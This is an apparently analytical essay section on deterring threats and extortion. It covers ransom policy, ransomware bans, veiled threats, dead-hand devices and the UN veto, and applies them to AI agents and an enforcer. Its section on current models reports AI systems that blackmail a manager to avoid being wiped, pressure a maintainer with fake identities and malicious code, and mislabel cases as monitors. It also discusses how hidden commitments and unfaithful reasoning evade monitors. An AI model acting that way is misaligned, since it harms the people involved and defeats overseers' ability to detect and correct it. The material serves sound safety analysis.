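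Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Their statistical model relates the number of kidnappings to earlier cases in which kidnappers won concessions, and allows the underlying rate to change at particular dates. They estimate that concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

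The estimates would mean that refusing concessions has prevented many kidnappings of Americans and Britons. But the groups differed less in practice than their official policies suggest. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions for hostages of each nationality. The last two groups overlap.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
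| European Union except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers who took Americans won concessions more often than those who took citizens of countries known for paying. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions and that the United States secretly made others. It is also hard to tell whether concessions cause later kidnappings. Where the police are weak, kidnappers are more likely both to get what they want and to strike again, so concessions and kidnappings could rise together even if neither caused the other.

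Other researchers have found no sign that paying ransoms makes a country's citizens more likely to be taken hostage. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorist, militant and pirate groups since 2001. Americans were the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. Loertscher and Milton, at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, also found little evidence that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality. They think kidnappers often take whoever happens to be within reach.

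This doesn't show that refusing to pay has no effect. Suppose kidnappers seize Westerners at random, every non-American brings a ransom of 100, and Americans bring nothing. Since about 19 per cent of the hostages were American, the average hostage would bring 81 instead of 100. Kidnappers might then take fewer people, but the French would benefit as much as the Americans. A comparison between nationalities would show no difference, even if the American policy had prevented kidnappings.

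Jenkins finds stronger evidence that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, but kidnappers are likely to go to prison and the crime is fairly rare. In several countries with different policies on concessions, kidnapping declined after the authorities destroyed the groups responsible, sometimes brutally.

### What happens to the hostages

The differences between nationalities are much larger after capture. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, compared with 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. The Islamic State in Syria released 14 of 16 hostages from continental Europe. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

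Refusing to pay probably explains part of this, because a hostage who can't be exchanged for anything is worth less alive. But the groups holding these hostages had other reasons to kill Americans. The United States was fighting or bombing several of these groups, and some used executions to attract recruits. Jenkins cites Loertscher and Milton's finding that jihadists killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6 per cent of theirs. Britain refused concessions in both cases, so its policy can't account for the whole difference. Private ransoms may explain some of it.

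France's change of policy in 2010 allows a comparison within one country. After a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, the French government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that attempt. These deaths can't be attributed to the reduction in ransoms alone, because rescues are dangerous. Germaneau's captors murdered him after the raid, and four more French hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for actual or threatened raids. France also kept paying some ransoms, so the deaths aren't evidence of what a strict refusal to pay would have done.

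### How paying affects the next demand

When one target refuses to pay, kidnappers can turn to another, as they did in Argentina in the 1970s. After the government refused to make concessions, the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead of officials. They first told companies to distribute food to the poor and later demanded cash. Jenkins writes that ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Counting only kidnapped officials might have made the government's policy look like a success.

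Insurers in the private ransom market try to prevent this kind of escalation. In *Kidnap: Inside the Ransom Business* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how these insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London, keep ransoms low and bring hostages home. The insurer pays for a specialist to advise the family or employer. The negotiator raises the offer slowly, in shrinking steps, so that the kidnappers conclude there is little money left. A quick, generous payment might free one hostage sooner, but it would raise the price of the next. Insurers expect to deal with further kidnappings, so they have a reason to care about that price that a frightened family does not.

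Kidnappers who want to collect future ransoms have a reason to release hostages after payment, since families would otherwise stop paying. Paying ransoms in an orderly way can therefore limit demands and protect victims, though it keeps kidnapping profitable. Shortland argues that governments disrupt this market when they pay terrorists far more than a family could.

Much of her evidence comes from people who work in the business and have an interest in making it look good. Insured hostages also tend to have experienced advisers and an employer able to pay, so their cases might turn out better than most even without the insurers' rules. The market works worst when kidnappers care more about killing or publicity than about money.

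### Italy's asset freeze

Italy tried to stop families from paying ransoms at all. A law of March 1991 restricted ransom insurance and required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family, which had previously been optional. One document published by the Italian Senate claims, based on the numbers, that the law deterred kidnappers. But *Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona* (Campus, Caruso and colleagues, 1996), a bill to change the freeze, cites a former anti-mafia prosecutor in Sardinia who had called the freeze absurd and uncivilised.

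Most of the decline in kidnapping came before the law. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) counts an average of 46 ransom kidnappings a year between 1974 and 1984, and ten a year between 1985 and 1994. After that, the crime largely disappeared. The freeze may have contributed to the last part of the decline, but other changes may have too. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, was moving into the more profitable drug trade, and politicians faced growing pressure from voters and television to stop the kidnappings.

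The kidnapping of Cesare Casella by the 'Ndrangheta in January 1988 shows why families might both want and fear a state block on further ransom payments. His family paid a billion lire, but the kidnappers called this a first instalment and asked for more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, though the law did not yet require this. Casella escaped in January 1990, after police had captured one of the kidnappers in an ambush. The freeze may have prevented another wasted payment, but it also limited what the family could offer.

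Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied how long 134 victims in Sardinia were held between 1960 and 2010. In their basic model, the law freezing families' assets had no significant effect. But kidnappings had been getting longer, and once they allowed for that trend, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day. They suggest that the law shortened some kidnappings, which were settled within days, before the authorities could act, and lengthened others, because families had to collect money secretly through friends.

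This is weak evidence that the freeze helped victims. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, and the result depends on assuming that kidnappings would otherwise have kept getting longer. A separate test links the law to more kidnappings of four days or less, but the estimated effect is practically zero. The data leave out hostages who died, so they can't show whether the freeze made survival more likely. They may also miss cases in which a family paid quickly and never told the police.

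### Harsher sentences and murdered hostages

Kidnappers may want to kill a hostage who could identify them, so Stigler's point about marginal deterrence applies to them. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) tested it using Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. Deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which narrowed the gap between that penalty and the one for murder. The death rate fell when Italy later raised the penalty for killing a hostage.

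The reversal makes the explanation more convincing than a single rise in deaths would. But an earlier version, *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* by Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, describes the cases as Sardinian rather than Italian, and the 2012 study counted only 28 deaths in Sardinia over fifty years. A few killings by one violent gang could change the pattern. Barbieri and Mete see no marked change in the death rate in national figures from 1972 to 1995, apart from a brief rise in 1989. Because their figures combine Sardinian gangs with several mafias, they could hide an effect confined to Sardinia.

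The Italian evidence modestly supports keeping a large gap between the penalty for making a threat and the penalty for carrying it out. It is much less useful to an enforcer deciding how large the gap should be.

### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Many also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Attackers can send the same threat to thousands of targets, much as A did with its threats to wipe archives. They often learn who a victim is only after breaking in.

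In 2021, North Carolina banned state agencies, local governments and public schools from paying ransomware attackers or even communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies and local governments the following year. It is hard to tell whether either law reduced attacks. Public bodies in two states are a tiny share of the possible victims, so attackers who search the whole internet for weak systems have little reason to change their methods. Comparing these states with their neighbours could also mislead, since a state may pass such a law because it has just suffered serious attacks.

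A breach at PowerSchool, a private company that stores school records, shows another limit. North Carolina's ban covered schools but not the company, which paid attackers who had stolen its data in December 2024 and promised to delete it. Extortionists still used the data in May 2025 to threaten individual school districts, including some in North Carolina.

The British government has proposed a wider ban covering public bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. After a consultation, it confirmed the plan in July 2025. Other victims would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could advise them and block payments to groups under sanctions. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, did not include the ban, so the ban still needed separate legislation.

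Australia has concentrated on finding out about payments. Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have had to report any ransomware payment within 72 hours. This could reveal payments that companies used to hide, though some may still stay silent out of shame or fear of legal trouble. Because victims who refuse to pay don't have to report, the government can't calculate a payment rate from the reports alone.

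Most current figures on ransomware payments come from private companies. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. It revises these totals as it identifies more of the attackers' accounts. The number of victims that attackers claimed rose by about half in 2025. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, reports that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients may differ from victims who deal with attackers alone.

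Bans can't explain much of this fall, because most of these victims were free to pay. Better backups probably helped, as did police operations against the main gangs. Fewer payments also don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. If an attack costs 10 and a payment brings in 100, the attacker still earns 13 per attack on average when only 23 per cent of victims pay. It may attack more victims to make up for the lost income, or demand more from those likely to pay.

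### Agents that can verify one another's policies

AI agents might avoid some of the weaknesses of no-concessions policies. If B could show A its source code, A would know that B would refuse to pay, without having to rely on a promise like a politician's. This would meet two of the conditions that Jenkins describes, but B's policy would also have to bind anyone who might pay on its behalf. If B's owner, a trading partner or another copy of B was willing to pay, A could threaten B and send the demand to them. And if A wanted to wipe the archive regardless of any ransom, B's refusal would not protect the archive.

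Verification would also let A choose its victims more carefully than most kidnappers can. Suppose nine out of ten agents refuse to pay, and A cannot tell which one would. As before, A gains 30 from a target that pays and loses 5 when it carries out a threat. A would gain 30 and lose 45 by threatening all ten, so it leaves them alone. If A can inspect their policies, it can threaten only the one that pays and gain 30 without losing anything. The nine are as safe as before, but the tenth loses the protection the others' refusals gave it.

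The tenth agent could decline to show its policy. But the nine that refuse have good reason to show theirs, so A would take secrecy as a sign that an agent might give in. A voluntary system for verifying refusals could therefore expose the agents least able to refuse. An enforcer could avoid this by introducing verification only once nearly every agent had a policy of refusing, or by protecting the remaining agents until they adopted one.

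## Detecting implicit threats and hidden commitments

An enforcer can punish, block or annul a threat only if it detects the threat. The earlier examples assumed a one in ten chance of detection, but the real chance would depend on how the threatener puts pressure on its target. Agent A, which can wipe agent B's archive and wants B's computing time, has at least four ways to pressure B.

| A's method | What B knows | What the enforcer could look for |
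|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat: A names the demand, the harm and the deadline | Everything it needs | The message |
| Veiled threat: A only hints | A's meaning, from the context | The message, its context and what B did next |
| Reputation: A has wiped the archives of agents that refused, and now merely asks | A's record | Earlier wipings and unusually generous concessions |
| Hidden commitment: A arms a switch and keeps quiet until it is useful | Nothing until A reveals the switch | The switch, or traces of its construction |

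A gains nothing from the switch while it stays hidden, because B can't give in to something it doesn't know about. But A can choose when to reveal it, for example after B's backups have failed.

### Why veiled threats work

A gangster tells a shopkeeper that it would be a shame if something happened to his store. The shopkeeper understands, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove what the gangster meant. A could word its own threat with different degrees of openness:

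- "Transfer the computing time by midnight or I will wipe your archive."
- "Could we settle the computing time before midnight? I would hate to see that archive damaged."
- "That's a fine archive. So many have been lost lately."

An innocent agent would never send the first message, but it might send the last one out of sympathy.

In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) show the advantage of hinting through the example of a driver who has run a red light and is considering bribing the police officer. Suppose the bribe would cost 50, a ticket 200 and an arrest for bribery 5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs the driver 200. An open bribe costs 2,525 on average, because an honest officer will make an arrest. A hint costs 125 on average, because a corrupt officer takes the money and an honest one, who can't prove anything, writes the ticket.

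This works only if corrupt officers act on weaker evidence than honest ones need. Honest officers need stronger evidence because they want to avoid false arrests, and some innocent drivers make the same remarks. In the simplest version of the model, where both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same way, the driver should either keep quiet or offer the bribe openly. With these costs, an open bribe is worthwhile only if fewer than about 3 per cent of officers are honest.

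People also hint when both sides know what is meant. Pinker and colleagues suggest that an open statement creates common knowledge, in which each side knows that the other knows, and so on. After a hint, both can carry on as if nothing had happened. A hint's meaning also depends on context, so an eavesdropper, such as an enforcer reading other agents' messages, is less sure of it than the intended listener is.

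A speaker can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are far more credible than others. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* reports an experiment in which people's interpretation of negated statements depended on whether the speaker tended to leave loopholes. An enforcer could likewise treat a remark about lost archives differently if it came from an agent that had wiped several archives. These findings concern people, though, and AI agents might develop hints that no human would recognise.

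### Two listeners

The driver faces one listener whose honesty he doesn't know, but A faces two, because B has to understand the threat and the enforcer must not be able to prove it. If the enforcer reads the same messages as B, knows the same context and needs the same degree of confidence to act, no wording will work for A. A veiled threat therefore works only if B and the enforcer differ in one of these ways, for example because the enforcer needs more proof to act or doesn't know a history that A and B share.

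When A threatens a stranger, an outsider can understand the threat almost as well as the target can. A ransomware gang has to tell its victims what it wants, how much and by when, and anyone else who sees the message will understand it too. A may also have to show the target that it can carry out the threat, which creates more evidence. The stranger might also be a decoy run by the enforcer. Lee and Pinker's *Rationales for Indirect Speech* describes speakers who seek deniability because they don't know whether the listener is cooperative or antagonistic, and decoys would put A in that position with every new target. But two agents that have dealt with each other for years might need only a single word to communicate a threat.

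Hinting lowers A's profit because some targets won't realise they are being threatened. In the earlier model, 40 per cent of targets paid 100 each, and carrying out a threat cost A 20. If half of those who would have paid don't recognise a veiled threat, only 20 per cent pay, and A's profit before penalties falls from 28 to 4 per threat. But if A has bound itself to act, it harms 80 targets in every 100 instead of 60. Pushing agents to hint instead of threatening openly would then reduce total harm only if they made more than a quarter fewer threats.

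A could start with a vague message and become more direct if B seemed receptive. Pinker and colleagues describe drivers doing this with police officers. So the enforcer would learn more from whole conversations than from single messages.

### Reputation and tacit collusion

When A relies on reputation, there may be no message to interpret. Competition law has long faced a similar problem. If two petrol stations agree by telephone to raise prices, they have formed a cartel. But prices could end up just as high without any agreement if each station watches the other's sign and realises that the other would match any price cut within the hour. Economists call this tacit collusion. The prospect of retaliation sustains it, even though neither station has mentioned retaliating.

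American courts don't treat parallel conduct as proof of an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had all refused to supply new releases to a suburban cinema in Baltimore, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict in their favour. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice similarly held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. Courts therefore look for additional evidence, such as secret meetings or behaviour that would have hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same.

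Even if an enforcer could prove an implicit threat, it would struggle to find a remedy. It couldn't sensibly order B to forget what A did to other agents, just as a judge can't sensibly order a petrol station to set its prices as if the one across the road didn't exist. B might even keep making concessions to A years after A had given up threats, leaving nobody to punish.

Regulators have had more success against the signals that make tacit collusion easier. In 1992, the U.S. Justice Department sued eight large airlines, alleging that they used a shared fare database to negotiate. An airline that disliked a rival's discount could cut fares on one of the rival's important routes and use codes in the database to link the cut to the discount. The airlines settled and accepted limits on these practices. An enforcer could similarly forbid agents from advertising what happened to those who refused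 them. It could also concentrate on punishing agents that carry out threats, since A can't build this kind of reputation without wiping some archives.

### What tests show about current models

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) reproduces an adapted version of the scenario. A model called Alex reads and sends email for a fictional company. It learns that a manager, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has different priorities. Alex's session begins seven minutes before the deadline. The chief executive is unreachable, only Kyle can stop the wipe, and a colleague writes that he doesn't know what might persuade Kyle.

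According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. These rates show that the models could recognise leverage and use it without being asked to. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the scenario gave the models a motive, a secret and a deadline, and closed off most other options.

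Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that its models have never blackmailed anyone in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. But in a more technical account from the company, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on situations much like the test lowered the measured blackmail rate without reducing misconduct in other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model to advise users on ethical dilemmas carried over better to other situations. An enforcer that certified agents using published scenarios would encourage developers to train for those scenarios, so it would need varied tests that developers hadn't seen.

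In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in 14 newer models. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and some models remarked that they might be in a test, so the results don't measure how often models behave this way in normal use.

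Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A rule against conditional announcements might not cover this case, because the agent did the harm first. But other maintainers who heard the story could feel pressure to accept an agent's code even if they received no message.

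A more serious case occurred in July 2026. The *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with several models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued.

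The agent used pressure and deception, but the report doesn't describe a stated threat. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and errors in the instructions made some runs seem impossible to solve legitimately. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Staff discovered the incident when they noticed unusual network traffic, and only then read what the agent had been doing.

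### Inspecting the agents themselves

An enforcer could look for threats before anyone sends them. If A were a short program, its code might contain a plain rule to wipe the archive after a refusal, but large trained models contain few rules that anyone can read. Leskelä notes that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still mostly can't explain its behaviour. Inspecting an agent one part at a time may not help, because the agent could use a harmless-looking part for a harmful purpose.

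Training records could show whether developers rewarded A for extracting payments. They would reveal less if a preference for wiping archives had spread through selection.

Many current models write out readable reasoning before they act, but it isn't obvious which parts affect their decisions. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had led four models to blackmail and regenerated it many times from different points. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the models lacked a drive for self-preservation, but an enforcer that searched only for stated motives could easily focus on the wrong sentences. In another experiment, a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question influenced a model's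 reasoning without being mentioned in it. The influence built up over many small steps, so no single sentence revealed it.

Even a perfect reading of A's mind could miss a commitment that A has placed elsewhere. Leskelä thinks requiring disclosure of every relevant fact would be impossibly strict. A might truthfully report that it has no plan to wipe anything, even though a switch it built last year, perhaps before the ban existed, will do so unless someone pays. A subagent or successor could hold the commitment instead. In the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so examining any one agent would have revealed only part of what was happening.

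The enforcer might do better to start from the target and ask which devices, accounts and programs can wipe B's archive, rather than search every agent for hidden commitments. This gives it a much shorter list to check, and B has every reason to help. The method fails when the harm could come from almost anywhere, as with an offensive drawing.

### False alarms and privacy

Suppose one message in 1,000 is a threat, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of innocent messages. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are threats, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent messages, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9 per cent, are correct. If one message in 100,000 were a threat, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

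Punishing every flagged sender would therefore punish more than ten innocent agents for each guilty one, so an enforcer would have to investigate flags before punishing anyone. For half the flags to be correct at the original rate of threats, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in 1,050. That would be difficult to achieve if agents made threats using hints that innocent agents also use.

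An AI monitor may also misreport what it finds. Lynch and colleagues showed models cases in which another model had refused its instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed them. When told that an accurate label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the stated consequence was reversed. The researchers had chosen cases that engage Claude models' values, and a stricter definition removed most of the errors. But a monitor that considered the enforcer's penalties unjust might shield the agents it was supposed to report.

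Monitoring everything also greatly reduces privacy. To find those 95 threats, the enforcer must read all 100,000 messages, including trade secrets, negotiating positions and whatever the senders most fear losing. Its narrow mandate would limit how it could use this information, but it would still have it, and anyone who broke into its records or took control of it could use the information for extortion.

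The enforcer would do better to start with complaints from targets. Suppose agents submit 1,000 messages they consider threatening, and a tenth of them are threats. The same monitor would flag 95 real threats and 9 innocent messages, so 91 per cent of its flags would be correct, and it would read only what the recipients had chosen to show it. It would miss targets that were too frightened to complain or wanted to hide a payment, and agents that gave in because of another agent's reputation would have no message to submit.

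For some of those cases, the enforcer could inspect dangerous equipment instead of conversations, much as arms inspectors count missiles. Its inspectors could be limited to reporting whether a device was set up to destroy something the rules protect. Threats that need no special equipment, such as the one about the drawings, would go undetected unless the enforcer read everyone's negotiations. An enforcer with a narrow mandate should probably accept missing some of them.

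## Threats made before the enforcer and threats against it

Suppose the enforcer finds a switch that A armed before the ban. A broke no rule when it made this commitment, so the enforcer needs a policy for such commitments. A might also threaten a catastrophe unless the enforcer exempts it from the ban.

### Commitments older than the rule

The treaty could honour old commitments, annul them, buy them out or have the enforcer physically prevent agents from carrying them out.

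Honouring earlier commitments may seem fair to A, but it would encourage other agents to copy A. Suppose the ban starts on day 100, and the treaty honours every commitment made before then. B has only 30 to give, the first agent to bind itself will get it, and a switch costs 2 to arm. On day 99, an agent that finds B still unclaimed gains 28 by arming a switch, because it will never have another chance. Its rivals can foresee this, so they would do better to arm theirs on day 98. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the one on which the negotiators announce the plan, so the promise would set off a commitment race before the ban began.

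Honouring only commitments made before a past cut-off date, such as the day the treaty talks became public, would remove most of this incentive. But agents could forge the dates, or guess that talks were coming and commit early.

Annulment gives agents no reason to hurry, and international law already has something like it. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) lists the emergence of a new peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of, among the things that can end an existing treaty. Annulment works when a commitment depends on somebody's obedience. If A has deposited 6 with a third party, the enforcer can order the third party to return the money whatever A does, so A has no reason to wipe the archive. But neither annulment nor a penalty can stop an automatic switch.

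| Response | Commitment held by a third party | Automatic switch | Result for an agent that arms a switch just before the start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | B pays 30 | B pays 30 | Gains 28 |
| Annul | A drops the threat | B loses the archive unless A can disarm the switch | Loses |
| Buy out for 30 | A releases the deposit | A disarms the switch, if it can | Gains 28 |
| Prevent | The archive is as safe as the enforcer's defences | The same | Loses, if the enforcer blocks at least 70 per cent of attempts |

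Buying out a switch removes the danger, but it rewards agents that build switches at the last minute as much as honouring the switches does. It could also attract agents that only pretend to have a switch. The enforcer should therefore pay only for switches that it can inspect and that were built before a cut-off date already in the past. Buying a switch makes most sense when only its builder knows how to disarm it safely.

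### The Soviet dead hand

A device that acts after its owner can no longer decide anything is often called a dead hand. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the system based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details.

In Blair's account, the general staff would activate the system by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. Equipment there would monitor for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected them, it would send a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting orders to fire. The missiles would launch without help from local crews. A small team at the radio station would have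 only mechanical tasks. Blair describes a test in November 1984 in which one missile relayed the order to another, which took off 40 minutes after the first.

Other accounts give people a larger role. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in Wired, says the system would have left the decision to one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Accounts also differ on the system's purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage from the same article in which two Soviet insiders say it was meant to restrain the country's own leaders. If retaliation was certain, nobody had to launch early on a doubtful warning. This might help explain why the Soviet authorities said so little about Perimeter in public, since only their own side needed to know about it.

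The same kind of device could respond to a missed payment instead of an attack, and an enforcer would need to know whether its staff can choose whether to set it off or only carry out procedures. The enforcer can order a man in a bunker not to press the button, but if the staff have no such choice, the order may achieve nothing once the system is active. Force could make matters worse. Jamming the general staff's communications, for example, would produce one of the signs that Perimeter's equipment was built to detect. The enforcer would do best to use the builder's own designs to dismantle such a device before anyone activates it.

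### The veto bargain of 1945

An agent can also demand an exemption in exchange for letting the enforcer be created. The great powers did something similar when they founded the United Nations.

James recounts that the leaders of the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union all wanted a veto in the Security Council. They disagreed about whether a power should be able to use it in a dispute to which it was a party, as the Soviet Union insisted. At Yalta in February 1945, the Americans and British gave up most of their objection and kept only a requirement that parties to a dispute abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement.

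Many smaller states objected to the veto when about fifty delegations met in San Francisco that spring. The Australian delegate, Herbert Evatt, could accept a veto over military action, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but not a veto over discussion. The American senator Tom Connally replied that the delegates could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up his copy as he spoke. The veto passed in committee by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

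The threat was credible because the Charter could take effect only once all five permanent members had ratified it, as the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* explains. The United Nations' *Sixty-First Plenary Meeting* (1946) shows that some delegates still resented the threat in a later debate. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines said the great powers had warned the others that they could have a Charter with a veto or no Charter. He also pointed out that Connally now opposed letting anyone veto arms inspections, and that Connally had asked how many people would be in jail if they had a "veto over the sheriff or the judge". The United States still voted against any move to amend the Charter.

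President Truman later wrote that the Senate would never have approved a Charter without the veto. In Schelling's terms, this made the American position closer to a warning than a threat. But Truman added that all his civil and military experts also wanted the veto, so the need for Senate approval, though real, was also a convenient reason to insist on it.

Some of the great powers' demands were less firm than they sounded. In June, the Soviet foreign minister insisted on a veto even over discussion. When an American envoy raised this demand with Stalin in Moscow, Stalin called it insignificant and dropped it. The US secretary of state believed that there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had insisted on it. According to *This Is It*, Time's report on the conference, the great powers did not have to yield at all, yet gave way on point after point.

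The exemption spread once the powers had secured it. France had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, but wanted one when it saw that others would have vetoes. James thinks that only three vetoes were essential to founding the organisation. The powers also controlled the limits of their exemption. The veto did not apply to procedural questions, but when the smaller states asked who would decide whether a question was procedural, they were told that the veto would apply to that decision too. The smaller states got only the prospect of a review conference, under rules that protected the great powers. All five vetoes have survived every attempt at reform.

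### When a founding compromise is extortion

Such a demand is extortion if it comes with a threat to make the other states worse off than the baseline, which here is the world without an enforcer, for example by starting a war that would otherwise have been avoided. A state that declines to join leaves the others at that baseline, so by this test the demand for the veto was hard bargaining rather than extortion.

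If China refused to sign without an exception for Taiwan (a carve-out), its refusal would pass the same test with respect to the other signatories, but the carve-out would expose Taiwan to attack. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman compares such a carve-out with the compromises in the US Constitution, including the one over the slave trade, which the states accepted because almost any union seemed better than none. Enslaved people suffered under that compromise and had no say in it, which is a reason for caution. A carve-out that exposes a third party to attack needs that party's consent, or the party at least needs protection from another source.

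The test is harder to apply when the enforcer will also bind states that don't sign. Forethought thinks countries outside a leading AI project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes if they thought the project was about to become a world government. In that case, the founders are changing the outsiders' position, so a threat to resist looks more like self-defence. Forethought recommends offering outsiders major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. An outsider that asks for such reassurances is protecting what it already has, unlike one that demands permission to invade a neighbour.

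Forethought also suggests making the first arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Carve-outs could also expire unless all the parties renewed them. By contrast, nobody can remove the UN veto without the agreement of the countries that hold it.

### A reputation for never conceding

Once the enforcer is in power, the usual reason for it not to give in to threats is that one concession invites more demands. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this argument is hard to justify. In his example, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another and must decide whether to fight each one that enters. An enforcer is in much the same position when it faces a series of agents that may each demand an exemption. Kreps and Wilson analyse a version of Selten's game in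 *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and the following numbers fit their model.

| Outcome | Agent | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no demand | 0 | 2 |
| The enforcer concedes | 0.5 | 0 |
| The enforcer refuses and the agent carries out its threat | −0.5 | −1 |

When the last agent makes its demand, refusing would leave the enforcer 1 worse off and there are no later agents to deter, so the enforcer concedes. The last agent will therefore get an exemption whatever happens earlier, so the enforcer also gains nothing by refusing the second-to-last agent. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so every agent gets an exemption. This result is called the chain-store paradox because most people would expect the enforcer to refuse early demands to discourage later ones.

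Kreps and Wilson show that a little doubt is enough to make this strategy work. Suppose the agents think there is a small chance that the enforcer prefers refusing to conceding. A single concession would prove that it doesn't, and every later agent would then make a demand. Even an enforcer that dislikes refusing will therefore refuse early demands to keep the agents unsure. The agents expect this and make no demands. With these numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to deter an agent as long as more than ten are still to come.

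More generally, suppose an agent gains b if the enforcer concedes and loses 1 − b if it refuses. With n agents left, the doubt must exceed bⁿ. If b is 0.9, an agent loses only 0.1 from a refusal, and a doubt of one in a thousand is enough only while at least 66 agents remain.

The argument is weakest when a single executed threat would be ruinous. Let L be the damage it would do, s the chance that the enforcer would survive it, and a the benefit of deterring each of n later agents. Refusing for the sake of reputation is worthwhile only if

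s × a × n > L.

If the enforcer is sure to survive and refusing would deter 20 later agents, each worth 2, it should refuse when the damage is below 40. A plague that did 1,000 of damage would far exceed that limit. If the threat would destroy the enforcer, s is zero, and it would face no later agents to deter. Kreps and Wilson find something similar when the future counts for little. With the numbers in the table, an enforcer that doesn't prefer refusing will give in to the first demand if it values each round less than a third as much as the one before.

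But a catastrophe would often ruin the threatener too. If an agent would gain 1 from an exemption and lose 99 by carrying out its threat, making the demand has a negative expected value when the chance of refusal is more than 1 per cent. The most dangerous agents are those that expect to survive the catastrophe or have little to lose.

Reputation also depends on some uncertainty about the enforcer, and the planned checks on the night watchman's training could remove that uncertainty. If everyone can see that the enforcer would give in, and everyone knows that the others can see this too, the paradox returns.

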